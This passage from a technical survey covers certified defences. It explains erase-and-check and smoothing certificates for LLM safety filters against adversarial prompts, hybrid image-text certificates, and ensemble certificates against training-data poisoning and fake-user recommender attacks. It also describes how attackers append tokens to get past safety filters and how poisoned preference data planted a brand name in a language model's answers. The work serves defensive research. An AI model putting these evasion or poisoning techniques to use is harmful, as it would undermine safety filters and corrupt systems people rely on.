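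Masking also covers arbitrary replacements, so it needs no synonym list. However, the list affects what the certificate means, because a synonym should not change the correct label, whereas replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the prediction.

### Filters for language-model prompts

A safety filter decides whether a request to a language model is harmful. An attacker trying to get past it has no reason to keep the changes subtle, and may add text longer than the request itself. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that synonym certificates do not cover such attacks.

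Erase-and-check guards only against harmful prompts being accepted as harmless, since nobody gains from making a harmless request look harmful. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on every version made by erasing up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) in a permitted way. If the filter flags any of these, the system rejects the prompt. When an attacker has added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the erased versions is the original request, so the system must reject the attacked prompt if the filter recognises the original as harmful.

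The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The next table gives the number of calls for a received prompt of 20 tokens. The other columns are measurements on 120 harmless test prompts with DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned as the filter.

| Permitted additions | Filter calls | Harmless prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 tokens at the end | 11 | about 98% | under 0.3 seconds |
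| Up to 10 tokens in one block, anywhere | 156 | 98.3% | 0.28 seconds |
| Up to 4 scattered tokens | 6,196 | 100% | 4.59 seconds |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 60,460 | 99.2% | 28.11 seconds |

The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on unattacked harmful requests, whatever the value of d. It was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT. DistilBERT was fine-tuned on other requests from the same collection, which probably inflated its score. A filter that rejected everything would also have perfect certified detection, so accuracy on harmless prompts matters just as much, but no certificate covers it. Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, for example when erasing a "not" makes a harmless question look dangerous.

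Checking a random 30% of the erased versions caught over 90% of attacked prompts in tests, but without a guarantee. Checking all of them comes with a guarantee, but it covers only added tokens, not attacks that reword the request.

### Smoothing a safety detector

Chen and colleagues certify a detector against replaced tokens by smoothing it. The noise independently masks each token, or replaces it with a random one, with probability β. Masking hides all r changed tokens with probability βʳ, so the share of noisy copies that the detector flags can fall by at most 1 − βʳ. At β = 0.1 and r = 2, this bound is 99 percentage points, which is too large to certify even a unanimous vote.

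The method works only because the system rejects a prompt when the detector flags as few as 4.6 in 100,000 of its noisy copies as harmful. At that threshold, certifying a budget of two tokens requires the detector to flag just over 99% of the noisy copies of the unattacked prompt. Raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average certified budget to zero.

With a million detector calls per prompt and random token replacement, the average certificate on 50 harmful requests covered 2.02 replaced tokens for a GPT-4o detector and 1.54 for Llama 3 8B. In a separate test, where the noise covered only the part of the prompt after the first ten tokens, plus some padding, the Llama detector's average was 6.41 tokens within that region. Running the defence also takes tens of thousands of calls to detect an attacked prompt at the edge of its certificate, because the detector may flag only about one in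 22,000 noisy copies as harmful.

Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens could change before a request might lose its harmful meaning. The average was 2.12, close to the certified two tokens, and a larger certificate would force the detector to reject some prompts that are no longer harmful. For longer requests, the method itself limits the certificate. At β = 0.25, masking cannot certify more than 7 tokens with this threshold and number of samples, even if the detector flags every copy. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the certificate averaged 6.84 tokens, while the estimate by hand was 14.60. Setting β to 1 gives an infinite certified budget, because the detector then sees none of the text that the attacker can change.

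Language models also behave erratically on text with large parts missing. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) fine-tunes the model on such text and removes parts only from the user's message, not from the operator's instructions. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt. The guarantee assumes that changing at least k characters of an adversarial suffix disables it with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε comes from tests on known attacks. An attack that tolerates more changes would break this assumption, so the guarantee is weaker than a certificate against every attack within a budget.

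### An image and a text together

Some safety filters judge a picture and a caption together, and the combination may be harmful when neither is harmful alone. An attacker may change both. Image and text certificates computed separately may not hold when both inputs change at once, even if each change stays within its certified budget.

Suppose 90% of noisy copies support the current label and the threshold is one half. The image noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, and the text noise masks each token with probability 0.7. If only the image changes, the certified radius is 1.28. If only one token changes, the share can fall to 60%, which is still above the threshold, so the label stays the same. If an attacker changes both the token and the image, the image radius has to be calculated from 60% instead of 90%, which makes it much smaller.

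Delattre and colleagues calculate the joint worst case in their work on hybrid smoothing. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the ratio used to rank a noisy copy is the text ratio multiplied by the image ratio. In the example, the worst base model first gives the label to every copy that shows the original token. These make up 30% of the copies, and the attacked input can never produce them. It takes the other 60% from the copies in which the token is masked, using a half-space as before. After the attack, the label's share is

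0.7 × Φ(1.07 − image distance),

which falls to one half at a distance of 0.50. The joint certificate is therefore one token and an image radius of 0.50, far below the 1.28 that the separate certificates suggest.

With text alone, the ranking contains groups of equal ratios, and the solution may have to split a group, which is the knapsack problem again. Gaussian noise in the image spreads each group's ratios over a continuous range, so a single cut-off on the joint ratio solves the problem exactly. A simple search finds this cut-off in under a second.

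Delattre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, with memes whose image and text were harmful only in combination. Among 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.99 with the text fixed and 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. These radii are much larger than those for ImageNet, mainly because the system uses the same threshold of 4.6 in 100,000. With σ = 1, an input flagged on only half of its noisy copies has a radius of 3.9.

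Replaced tokens were much harder to certify against than appended ones. The average text budget was 1.02 tokens for text-only smoothing and 0.33 for the hybrid. Noise over the whole text at β = 0.25 left the smoothed classifier with about a third of its original accuracy on these examples, while noise confined to appended tokens left it above 90%. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 processor, compared with 156 for the image alone.

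The same research tested random masking on both the image and the text, counting each image patch or text token as one part. With half the parts of each input kept, an average of 12% of the masked copies were flagged as harmful, and none of the 100 examples could be certified. Changing one part can alter half the votes at that setting, so 12% is far too few for a certificate. The harmful meaning depended on a few words and image regions, and random masking usually removed at least one of them.

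Masking works better against a patch that covers one compact area of an ordinary photograph. For an image 32 pixels wide, the classifier can vote once for each vertical band 4 pixels wide, with the rest of the image masked and the bands wrapping round at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands, so a lead of more than 16 votes gives a deterministic certificate. This requires 32 model calls.

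### What one unit of budget means

A budget of 2 or 20 means little without its unit.

| Unit | What the attacker may do with it | Example of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| l2 distance of 1 | Move one colour value across its full range, or many values slightly | 52.4% of ImageNet images, with a diffusion denoiser |
| One pixel | Give it any colour | Median of 16 pixels on ImageNet |
| One edge | Link or unlink any two nodes | 71.2% of Cora-ML nodes at 20 additions |
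| One injected node | Add it with any number of edges | One vote per node when the graph is split by node |
| One replaced token | Put any token in its place | Average of 2.02 tokens for a GPT-4o detector |
| One added token | Insert it where the threat model allows | 92% of harmful requests, with more filter calls for longer additions |

Replacing sixteen pixels, about 0.03% of an ImageNet photograph, would hardly ever change what a person sees. Twenty edges are a tiny part of the Cora-ML citation graph but over three times as many as a typical paper has, so an attacker who adds them all to one paper can give it mostly false neighbours. Changing two tokens can reverse the meaning of a short request. Image certificates could therefore cover much larger changes before the correct answer changes, while certificates for replaced words in short prompts could cover hardly any more.

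## Certificates against poisoned training data

Someone who reports spam as harmless mail can teach a spam filter to accept it. Poisoning attacks like this change the training set, so a certificate against them has to cover both training and prediction. Checking every dataset an attacker could produce is impractical, because each would require training a new model. Most certification methods instead use an ensemble and limit how many of its models a single training example can influence.

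### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use three steps:

1. A fixed hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, it adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k.
2. The program trains a separate base model on each part.
3. Every base model votes on the test input, and the class with the most votes wins.

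Which part an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example cannot move any other. The change therefore affects only one part and at most one model's vote. Training must also be repeatable, or the other models might change by chance, so the program sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seeds.

Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and the votes are 600 for the winner, 350 for the runner-up and 50 for other classes. The attacker does best by turning votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up, which narrows the lead of 250 by two each time. After 125 changes, the two classes are tied at 475. The prediction therefore survives any 125 insertions or deletions if ties favour the winner, and any 124 if they favour the runner-up.

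Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. A budget of 125 changes therefore covers 62 altered examples.

The certificate is deterministic and holds for any repeatable base learner. It also applies to a test input that carries a backdoor trigger, but guarantees only that the ensemble classifies that input as it would have after training on clean data. If the trigger causes even a cleanly trained ensemble to misclassify the input, the certificate does not help.

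### The cost of small training sets

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. Training times are totals for one graphics processor.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Training time |
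|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

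With k parts, even a unanimous vote can withstand only k/2 changes, so large certificates need many parts. But more parts leave less data for each model, which lowers its accuracy. Voting makes up for some of this loss when the models make different mistakes. The method works well for handwritten digits, which a model can partly learn from 20 examples, and much less well for the objects in CIFAR-10.

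The best number of parts depends on how many changes the attacker can make to the training data. With partition voting on CIFAR-10, using 250 parts instead of 50 lowers the median certificate but raises certified accuracy at 20 changes from 19.4% to 34.0% (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*).

Partition voting loses more accuracy on larger classification problems. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. One model trained on all 1.28 million images had 52.5% accuracy. Splitting the training set into three parts lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and splitting it into sixteen lowered it to 18.3%, although sixteen parts can certify at most eight changes.

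One suggested estimate of how many parts a dataset can be split into is its size divided by the number of examples a model needs to reach the desired accuracy. Training a single model on a small fraction of the data is a way to find that number of examples with little compute. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the same ratio limits how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate, up to a constant factor. If that is true, partition voting is close to optimal when its base learner needs as little data as possible, and the main way to improve it is to find learners that need less.

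Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each is trained on little data and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by √k, and training sixteen models then took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single model. Prediction was still slower, because every input has to pass through every model. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

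### Bagging

Bagging trains each base model on a random sample of s training examples, drawn with replacement, and takes a majority vote. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 to improve accuracy. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also resists poisoning, by an argument much like the one for random masking. If an attacker modifies r of the n training examples, a sample misses all of them with probability

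(1 − r/n)^s.

The winner is safe if its lead is more than twice the share of votes from samples that contain modified examples. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, with s = 100 and r = 100, a sample avoids the modified images with probability 84.6%, so the winner needs a lead of about 31 percentage points. It needs 18 points if the attacker can only insert examples, and 15 if the attacker can only delete them. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the base learner.

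Computing the exact vote shares would require training a model on every possible sample. Jia and colleagues instead train 1,000 models and use Clopper–Pearson bounds, so the certificates are probabilistic. They use the same models for all 10,000 test images and divide the permitted error of 0.001 among the images, so every certificate in the test set is correct with 99.9% confidence. Wang and colleagues object that an online service has no fixed number of inputs, so the total chance of an error keeps growing. Partition voting has no such error, regardless of the number of inputs.

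The two methods' accuracies are hard to compare directly because bagging counts a modified example as one change, while partition voting counts it as a deletion and an insertion. On MNIST, bagging has 91.1% certified accuracy against 100 poisoned examples, including modified ones. Partition voting with 1,200 parts has 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions, but 86.5% against 200, the equivalent of 100 modified examples. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report certified accuracy below 40% for bagging and above 46% for partition voting at 10 poisoned examples. Partition voting falls to about 34% if the attacker modifies examples, so its advantage is clear only against insertions and deletions.

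### Attacks that change only labels

If an attacker can change labels but not images, the images remain trustworthy. Levine and Feizi use this in a second version of partition voting, where every base model learns visual features from all the training images without labels, then learns to classify them using only the labels in its own part. The method assigns images to parts by their position in a sorted list that ignores labels, so flipping a label affects only one part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, accuracy is 89.0%, compared with 44.5% for the first version, and the median certificate covers 392 label flips.

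Earlier in 2020, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, had applied smoothing to the labels. The smoothing proof holds for any function, including one that takes a training set, trains a model and returns a prediction. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a model and recording its prediction, over and over. With two classes, if the winning class has a share p of these predictions, it survives r adversarial flips whenever

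r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, this certifies only 4 flips. Certifying 100 flips would require the losing class to have a share below about 10^−30, which is too small to establish with any feasible number of trained models.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier, fitted by least squares to fixed features. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels. The losing share can therefore be bounded with Chernoff's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to be from its mean. The certificate is deterministic and needs only one fitted model.

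The smoothed classifier was tested on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Flipping at most 23 training labels was enough to change an undefended model's prediction for more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier had 81.3% certified accuracy at 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, it had 50% certified accuracy at 175 flips, and partition voting later reached the same accuracy at more than twice as many.

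### Getting more from the votes

Partition voting assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for its rival. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation makes votes harder to change by letting the training sets overlap. It divides the data into k × d small pieces and trains k × d models, each on d pieces. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, but each example now reaches d models. Those d models rarely all vote for the winner. The attacker gains nothing by poisoning the ones that already vote for the rival, and the certificate takes this into account. However, training takes d times as long.

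*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. Each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, even if it first voted for another class. In the example with 1,000 parts, suppose 40 of the 50 models that first voted for other classes prefer the winner. The second round is then 640 to 360, and the prediction survives 140 changes instead of 125. The attacker could also try to keep the winner out of the second round or bring a third class into it, but here either would take more changes.

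The table shows certified accuracy in percent. "Averaged run-off" trains 16 models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores before the vote. Finite Aggregation also uses 16 times as many models as partition voting.

| Dataset and parts | Insertions or deletions | Partition voting | Finite Aggregation | Run-off | Averaged run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 100 | 92.11 | 92.75 | 92.38 | 92.70 |
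| MNIST, 1,200 | 300 | 77.12 | 78.91 | 79.43 | 81.75 |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 500 | 32.42 | 31.97 | 37.15 | 44.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 58.07 | 60.55 | 59.80 | 61.87 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 46.44 | 48.85 | 49.09 | 52.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 20 | 19.36 | 19.90 | 21.30 | 27.47 |
| GTSRB, 50 | 10 | 74.15 | 74.66 | 74.88 | 77.84 |
| GTSRB, 50 | 20 | 49.12 | 47.52 | 51.34 | 57.97 |

The simple run-off offers the best trade-off between robustness and training time, since it improves on partition voting at every budget in the table without extra training. For 250 parts on CIFAR-10, it needed about 3 hours of training, compared with 47.3 for Finite Aggregation. Rezaei and colleagues report 47.61% for the averaged run-off with 32 models per part on CIFAR-10 at 20 changes, 20 points higher than with 16 models. The same doubling changed the GTSRB figure by less than half a point, so the CIFAR-10 result needs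 confirmation.

These percentages are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned dataset for each test image. In practice, the attacker has to use one dataset for all the test images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, use an integer program to bound how many predictions a single poisoned dataset can change at once. Accounting for this makes little difference when the attacker's budget is tiny. For one insertion or deletion on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, Wang and colleagues found that guaranteed accuracy rises from 67.85% to 68.79%.

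### Looking inside the training process

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still describe partition-based voting as the state of the art against general poisoning. For label flips, they drop its most pessimistic assumption, that one flip is enough to change a base model's vote. Their method calculates how many flips each model can withstand, then solves a knapsack problem to find the fewest flips that could change the majority. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, ties favour the winner, and changing any model's vote takes 20 flips. An attacker has to change three votes, which takes 60 flips, so the method certifies the prediction against 59 flips. Ordinary partition voting would certify it against 2.

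Mohgaonkar and colleagues count the flips by studying infinitely wide networks, for which training is equivalent to a simpler kernel method. With two classes, the prediction is again a weighted sum of labels, so the best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. On CIFAR-10, with strongly regularised base models, splitting the training data into 10 parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, and splitting it into 1,000 parts gave 173. A single model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

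Strong certificates may therefore not need thousands of models. But 219 flips is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified with 1,000 parts and a different base model. The certificates are also exact only for networks of infinite width, so they are approximations for real ones.

Other researchers certify the ordinary training of a single network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the weights an attacker could produce, either by altering training data within limits or by inserting arbitrary examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that an earlier method of this type gave bounds so loose that they became useless after a few training steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives sound and complete certificates for standard training, but exact certification requires a lot of computation. An earlier exact method for label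 flips, also based on integer programming, was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

Graphs have too few labels and edges to split into many parts. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the edges into more than about 30 parts made the ensemble less accurate than a network that ignores edges. When the attacker can poison both labels and edges, the practical limit is around 10 parts.

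For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trains 20 models on separate parts of the preference data, which shows which of two answers people prefer. The researchers poisoned 10% of this data to make a small model, OLMo-1B, insert a chosen name into its answers. When the name was "Starbucks", the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.56% of the time against the 20-model ensemble. No certificate covers this much poisoning, because a vote among 20 models can withstand at most 10 changes.

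Wang and Feizi suggest that this extra robustness arises because many attacks need a minimum number of poisoned examples to work, and splitting the data leaves each model with fewer. They planted a one-pixel trigger in 1,281 ImageNet training images, and the attack's success rate fell from 67.4% against a single model to 0.35% against sixteen. With a 16-by-16-pixel trigger, which is easier to learn, it fell only from 99.5% to 99.0%.

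## Recommender systems against fake users

Anyone who can open an account can poison a recommender system, because each account's activity becomes training data. A recommender system suggests items such as films or products to each user, based on what all users have rated, bought or watched. It stores this history in a rating matrix with one row per user and one column per item. An entry may be a score from 1 to 5, with 0 for an item the user has not rated. Many services record only a 1 for a purchase or a view, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes this kind of data as more common in practice. The system predicts how much each user would like the items they have not rated and recommends the N items with the highest predictions, which is called top-N recommendation.

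In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) derived a certificate for these lists that holds whatever ratings the fake users give. In a talk on the work, Jia and colleagues illustrated the attack with four users, five items and one recommendation per user. A dash marks an item the user has not rated.

| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Recommended before | Recommended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
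| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | – | – | Item 5 | Item 4 |
| 2 | 4 | – | 5 | – | – | Item 5 | Item 5 |
| 3 | – | – | 5 | 1 | 4 | Item 1 | Item 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | – | – | 4 | Item 3 | Item 3 |
| Fake | – | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | | |

The fake user's row changes what two of the four genuine users see, although their own ratings are the same as before.

### Fake-user threat models

Attackers usually cannot edit a genuine user's history, so they add fake accounts, which is called shilling. In their survey *Robust Recommender System*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from editing an item's description to make it look more attractive. A targeted attack promotes or suppresses particular items, while an untargeted one makes recommendations worse in general. *Spattack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as typically more harmful in practice, because they can bias what people see without anyone noticing.

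The attack in *IndirectAD* (2025) promoted items on four public datasets when as few as 0.05% of users were fake. Its fake profiles link the promoted item to a second "trigger" item, which takes fewer accounts than promoting the item directly. Other attacks make the accounts look more genuine. For systems that also use reviews, *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) generates fake profiles with written reviews as well as ratings. In federated systems, where users' devices compute the training updates, an attacker can send harmful updates instead of ratings. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) found that a few malicious devices could stop training from converging, even in systems with defences.

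PORE's threat model covers only attacks that add fake users. The attacker can add at most e of them but knows every genuine rating and the whole algorithm. Each fake user can give any rating to any number of items. In MovieLens-100k, a standard dataset of about 100,000 film ratings, one fake user could rate all 1,682 films, while a genuine user rated 106 on average.

### Why a list needs a different certificate

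The bagging certificate for classifiers carries over to recommendation if each user is treated as a test input and each item as a label. But classification has one correct label per input, whereas a user may like dozens of items, and an attack may replace only some of the recommended items.

A long list of recommendations is easier to change in part than a single label but harder to replace completely. Suppose each base model casts one vote. If the output is a single label, an attacker who controls more than half the votes can always choose it, and one who controls less than half cannot overturn a unanimous vote by the other models. If the output is a list of ten items, an attacker needs only a little over one eleventh of the votes to be sure of getting a chosen item into it, because the remaining votes, spread over ten other items, leave at least one of them with less than one eleventh.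 To be sure of replacing the whole list, the attacker needs more than ten elevenths, because the genuine votes might all go to one item.

Recommendation also differs from classification in that the user's own ratings are part of the training data. Many algorithms can recommend items only to users whose ratings they were trained on, so a model trained on a sample of users cannot contribute a vote for users outside that sample.

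### How PORE builds its list

PORE can use any recommendation algorithm as its base. It works as follows:

1. Draw s different users at random from the n users in the matrix.
2. Train a base recommender on their rows alone.
3. Have it recommend N′ items to each user in the sample, and none to anyone else.
4. Repeat with new samples, and count how often each item is recommended to each user.
5. Recommend to each user the N items with the highest counts.

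The item probability p_i is the share of all possible samples whose base recommender would recommend item i to a given user. MovieLens-100k has 943 users, so with s = 200 each user appears in 200/943 of the samples, and no item probability can exceed about 0.212.

The guarantee concerns a chosen set of items I_u for user u. The system is (e, r)-provably robust for that user if

|I_u ∩ list recommended to u| ≥ r for every poisoned matrix with at most e fake users.

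Here r is the certified intersection size. If I_u is the list that the system recommends without an attack, at least r of its items will still be recommended under any attack. If I_u is a set of items the user is known to like, at least r of those items will be recommended under any attack.

### The shift that fake users can cause

The proof compares samples of s users from the clean matrix, which has n users, with samples of s users from the poisoned matrix, which has n′ = n + e users because the attack adds e fake ones. A fraction τ = C(n, s)/C(n′, s) of the samples from the poisoned matrix contain no fake users, and these are exactly the samples that were possible before the attack. An item with probability p before the attack therefore has probability at least τp after it.

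A rival item can gain at most the votes from samples that contain both user u and a fake user. These make up a share s/n′ − τs/n of all samples. Item i is sure to stay ahead of item j if

τp_i > τp_j + s/n′ − τs/n.

Dividing by τ gives p_i > p_j + σ, where

σ = (s/n′) × C(n′, s)/C(n, s) − s/n.

For 943 users and s = 200, σ ≈ 0.057 with one fake user and σ ≈ 0.48 with five. These values are larger than the actual rise in an item's probability, because dividing by τ also accounts for the votes that genuine items may lose. An item that no base recommender chose before the attack can reach a probability of about 0.045 with one fake user and 0.146 with five.

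Comparing items one at a time already fails with three fake users, because σ is about 0.219 and the highest possible item probability is 0.212. Even an item that every base recommender chose for this user could not be certified against a rival that none of them chose.

### The joint bound and Theorem 1

The comparison is too pessimistic because it counts all of the attacker's votes toward every rival item at once. If each base recommender names only one item, the attacker must divide the votes among rivals to push several of them into the list.

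Theorem 1 takes this into account. For a set I_u of k items, the certified intersection size r is the largest r′ between 1 and min(k, N) for which

p(r′) > the smaller of q + σ and [minimum over c of (Q_c + N′σ)/c].

If no r′ satisfies the condition, r is zero. The new symbols are defined as follows:

- p(r′) is a lower bound on the probability of the r′-th most probable item in I_u.
- The "rivals" are the N − r′ + 1 items outside I_u with the highest upper bounds on their probabilities, and q is the lowest of those bounds.
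- Q_c is the sum of the c lowest upper bounds among the rivals, where c can be any whole number from 1 to N − r′ + 1.

The original formula also rounds the probabilities to multiples of 1/C(n, s), which makes no practical difference.

To see why the condition works, suppose an attack leaves fewer than r′ items from I_u in the list. Then the list contains at least N − r′ + 1 outside items, all with at least as many votes as some item that had a probability of p(r′) or more. The outside item with the fewest votes cannot have more than the average of any c of them. Each base recommender recommends N′ items, so the attacker can add at most N′σ in total to those c items, in the rescaled units. Jia and colleagues make this argument exact with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma that handles several items at once.

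Suppose N = 10, N′ = 1 and there is one fake user. A user likes five films, which have probabilities 0.040, 0.025, 0.015, 0.002 and 0.001. The ten other films with the highest probabilities have 0.030, 0.020, 0.015, 0.012, 0.010, 0.008, 0.006, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.003. Without an attack, the list includes three of the five films the user likes.

A binary search finds r. As r′ rises, p(r′) falls and the right-hand side of the condition rises, so each check rules out all the larger values or all the smaller ones:

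1. The search starts at r′ = 3, halfway between 1 and 5. There are eight rivals, and the lowest six have a total of 0.056. Adding σ and dividing by six gives 0.0188, the smallest value for any c. The third film has only 0.015, so the condition fails.
2. At r′ = 2 there are nine rivals, and the lowest seven have a total of 0.060. The bound is 0.0167, and the second film has 0.025, so the condition holds.

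The certified intersection size is therefore 2. Comparing items one at a time would certify nothing, because even the weakest of the ten rivals could reach 0.003 + 0.057 = 0.060, which is more than the strongest film's 0.040.

The table shows the most that the theorem could certify for 943 users, s = 200, N = 10 and N′ = 1, ignoring sampling error. Reaching these limits would require all the clean votes to be divided equally among the certified items. The second column gives the share of the user's votes that come from samples containing a fake user.

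| Fake users | Votes the attacker may control | σ | Most items certified one at a time | Most items certified jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.057 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.129 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.219 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.480 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 91% | 2.03 | 0 | 1 |

With eleven fake users, the attacker may control more than ten elevenths of the votes, and no certificate is possible at these settings. A smaller sample size s lowers the attacker's share because fewer samples contain a fake user. But it also gives each base recommender less data to learn from.

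### Certified precision and recall

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of each user's ratings during training. Precision@N is the share of the N recommended items that are among the hidden ones. Recall@N is the share of the hidden items that appear in the list. Taking the hidden items as I_u turns the certified intersection size into a lower limit on both:

certified Precision@N = r/N and certified Recall@N = r/(number of hidden items).

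In the example, one fake user cannot lower precision from 0.3 to below 0.2, or recall from 0.6 to below 0.4. Jia and colleagues also report a certified F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two lower bounds, which here is 4/15 (about 0.27). They average each measure over the genuine users.

None of the three depends on the order of recommendations, so an attack could move a certified item from first place to tenth without affecting the measures. They also require a list of items the user likes, which an operator can know only from past behaviour.

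PORE estimates these probabilities by training T base recommenders and computing Clopper–Pearson bounds. It divides a total error probability of 0.001 among all users and items, so each bound for MovieLens-100k has an error probability of less than one in a billion. The certificates for all 943 users then hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

### Results on MovieLens

Jia and colleagues tested two base algorithms, hiding a quarter of each user's ratings. Item-based recommendation, a version of which Amazon has used, finds items with rating patterns similar to those of items the user already likes. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) learns to rank items a user has chosen above the rest. The table shows Precision@10 without an attack, using samples of 300 users for the smaller dataset and 1,000 for the larger.

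| Dataset | Base algorithm | One ordinary recommender | PORE ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | Item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens-100k | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens-1M | Item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

Voting therefore reduces accuracy only slightly or not at all here, unlike partition voting on CIFAR-10. Recall fell slightly for BPR on the smaller dataset, from 0.182 to 0.173. Each base recommender still trains on a sixth to a third of the users, and a few hundred people's tastes may be enough to show which films appeal to the same people.

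By default, the certificates used 100,000 base recommenders, N′ = 1, and samples of 200 users for MovieLens-100k and 500 for MovieLens-1M. Larger samples improved the certified results against very few fake users but worsened them against more. Raising N′ had a similar effect, since a poisoned base recommender can then vote for several competing items. A few base recommenders were enough for good recommendations, but certificates needed many more because the bounds on the item probabilities are loose when there are few votes.

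*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) reports certified figures on MovieLens-100k for both PORE and its own method, described below. Each recommendation list has ten items, and the base algorithm is again item-based recommendation.

| Measure | Method | No fake users | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified precision | PORE | 0.203 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Certified precision | Node-aware | 0.209 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
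| Certified recall | PORE | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Certified recall | Node-aware | 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.021 |

Precision without an attack is lower than in the first table largely because this test hid only 15% of each user's ratings, leaving fewer hidden films to find. With no fake users, PORE's list contains about two hidden films on average. With three fake users, which is 0.3% of the user base, PORE guarantees an average of about half a hidden film per user, and with ten, about one for every seven users. Real attacks may do much less damage, since the certificate has to allow for a base algorithm that gives every poisoned vote to the worst possible item.

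Jia and colleagues also adapted the bagging certificate from classifiers to recommender systems, comparing each item with its single strongest rival. PORE certified substantially more on both datasets. On MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, bagging's certified precision and recall fell to zero with one fake user, while PORE still gave non-zero guarantees. That test used samples of 5,000 users and only 1,000 base recommenders because each took longer to train. Fewer votes loosen the probability bounds, which probably contributed to bagging's zero scores.

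### A successor and some earlier guarantees

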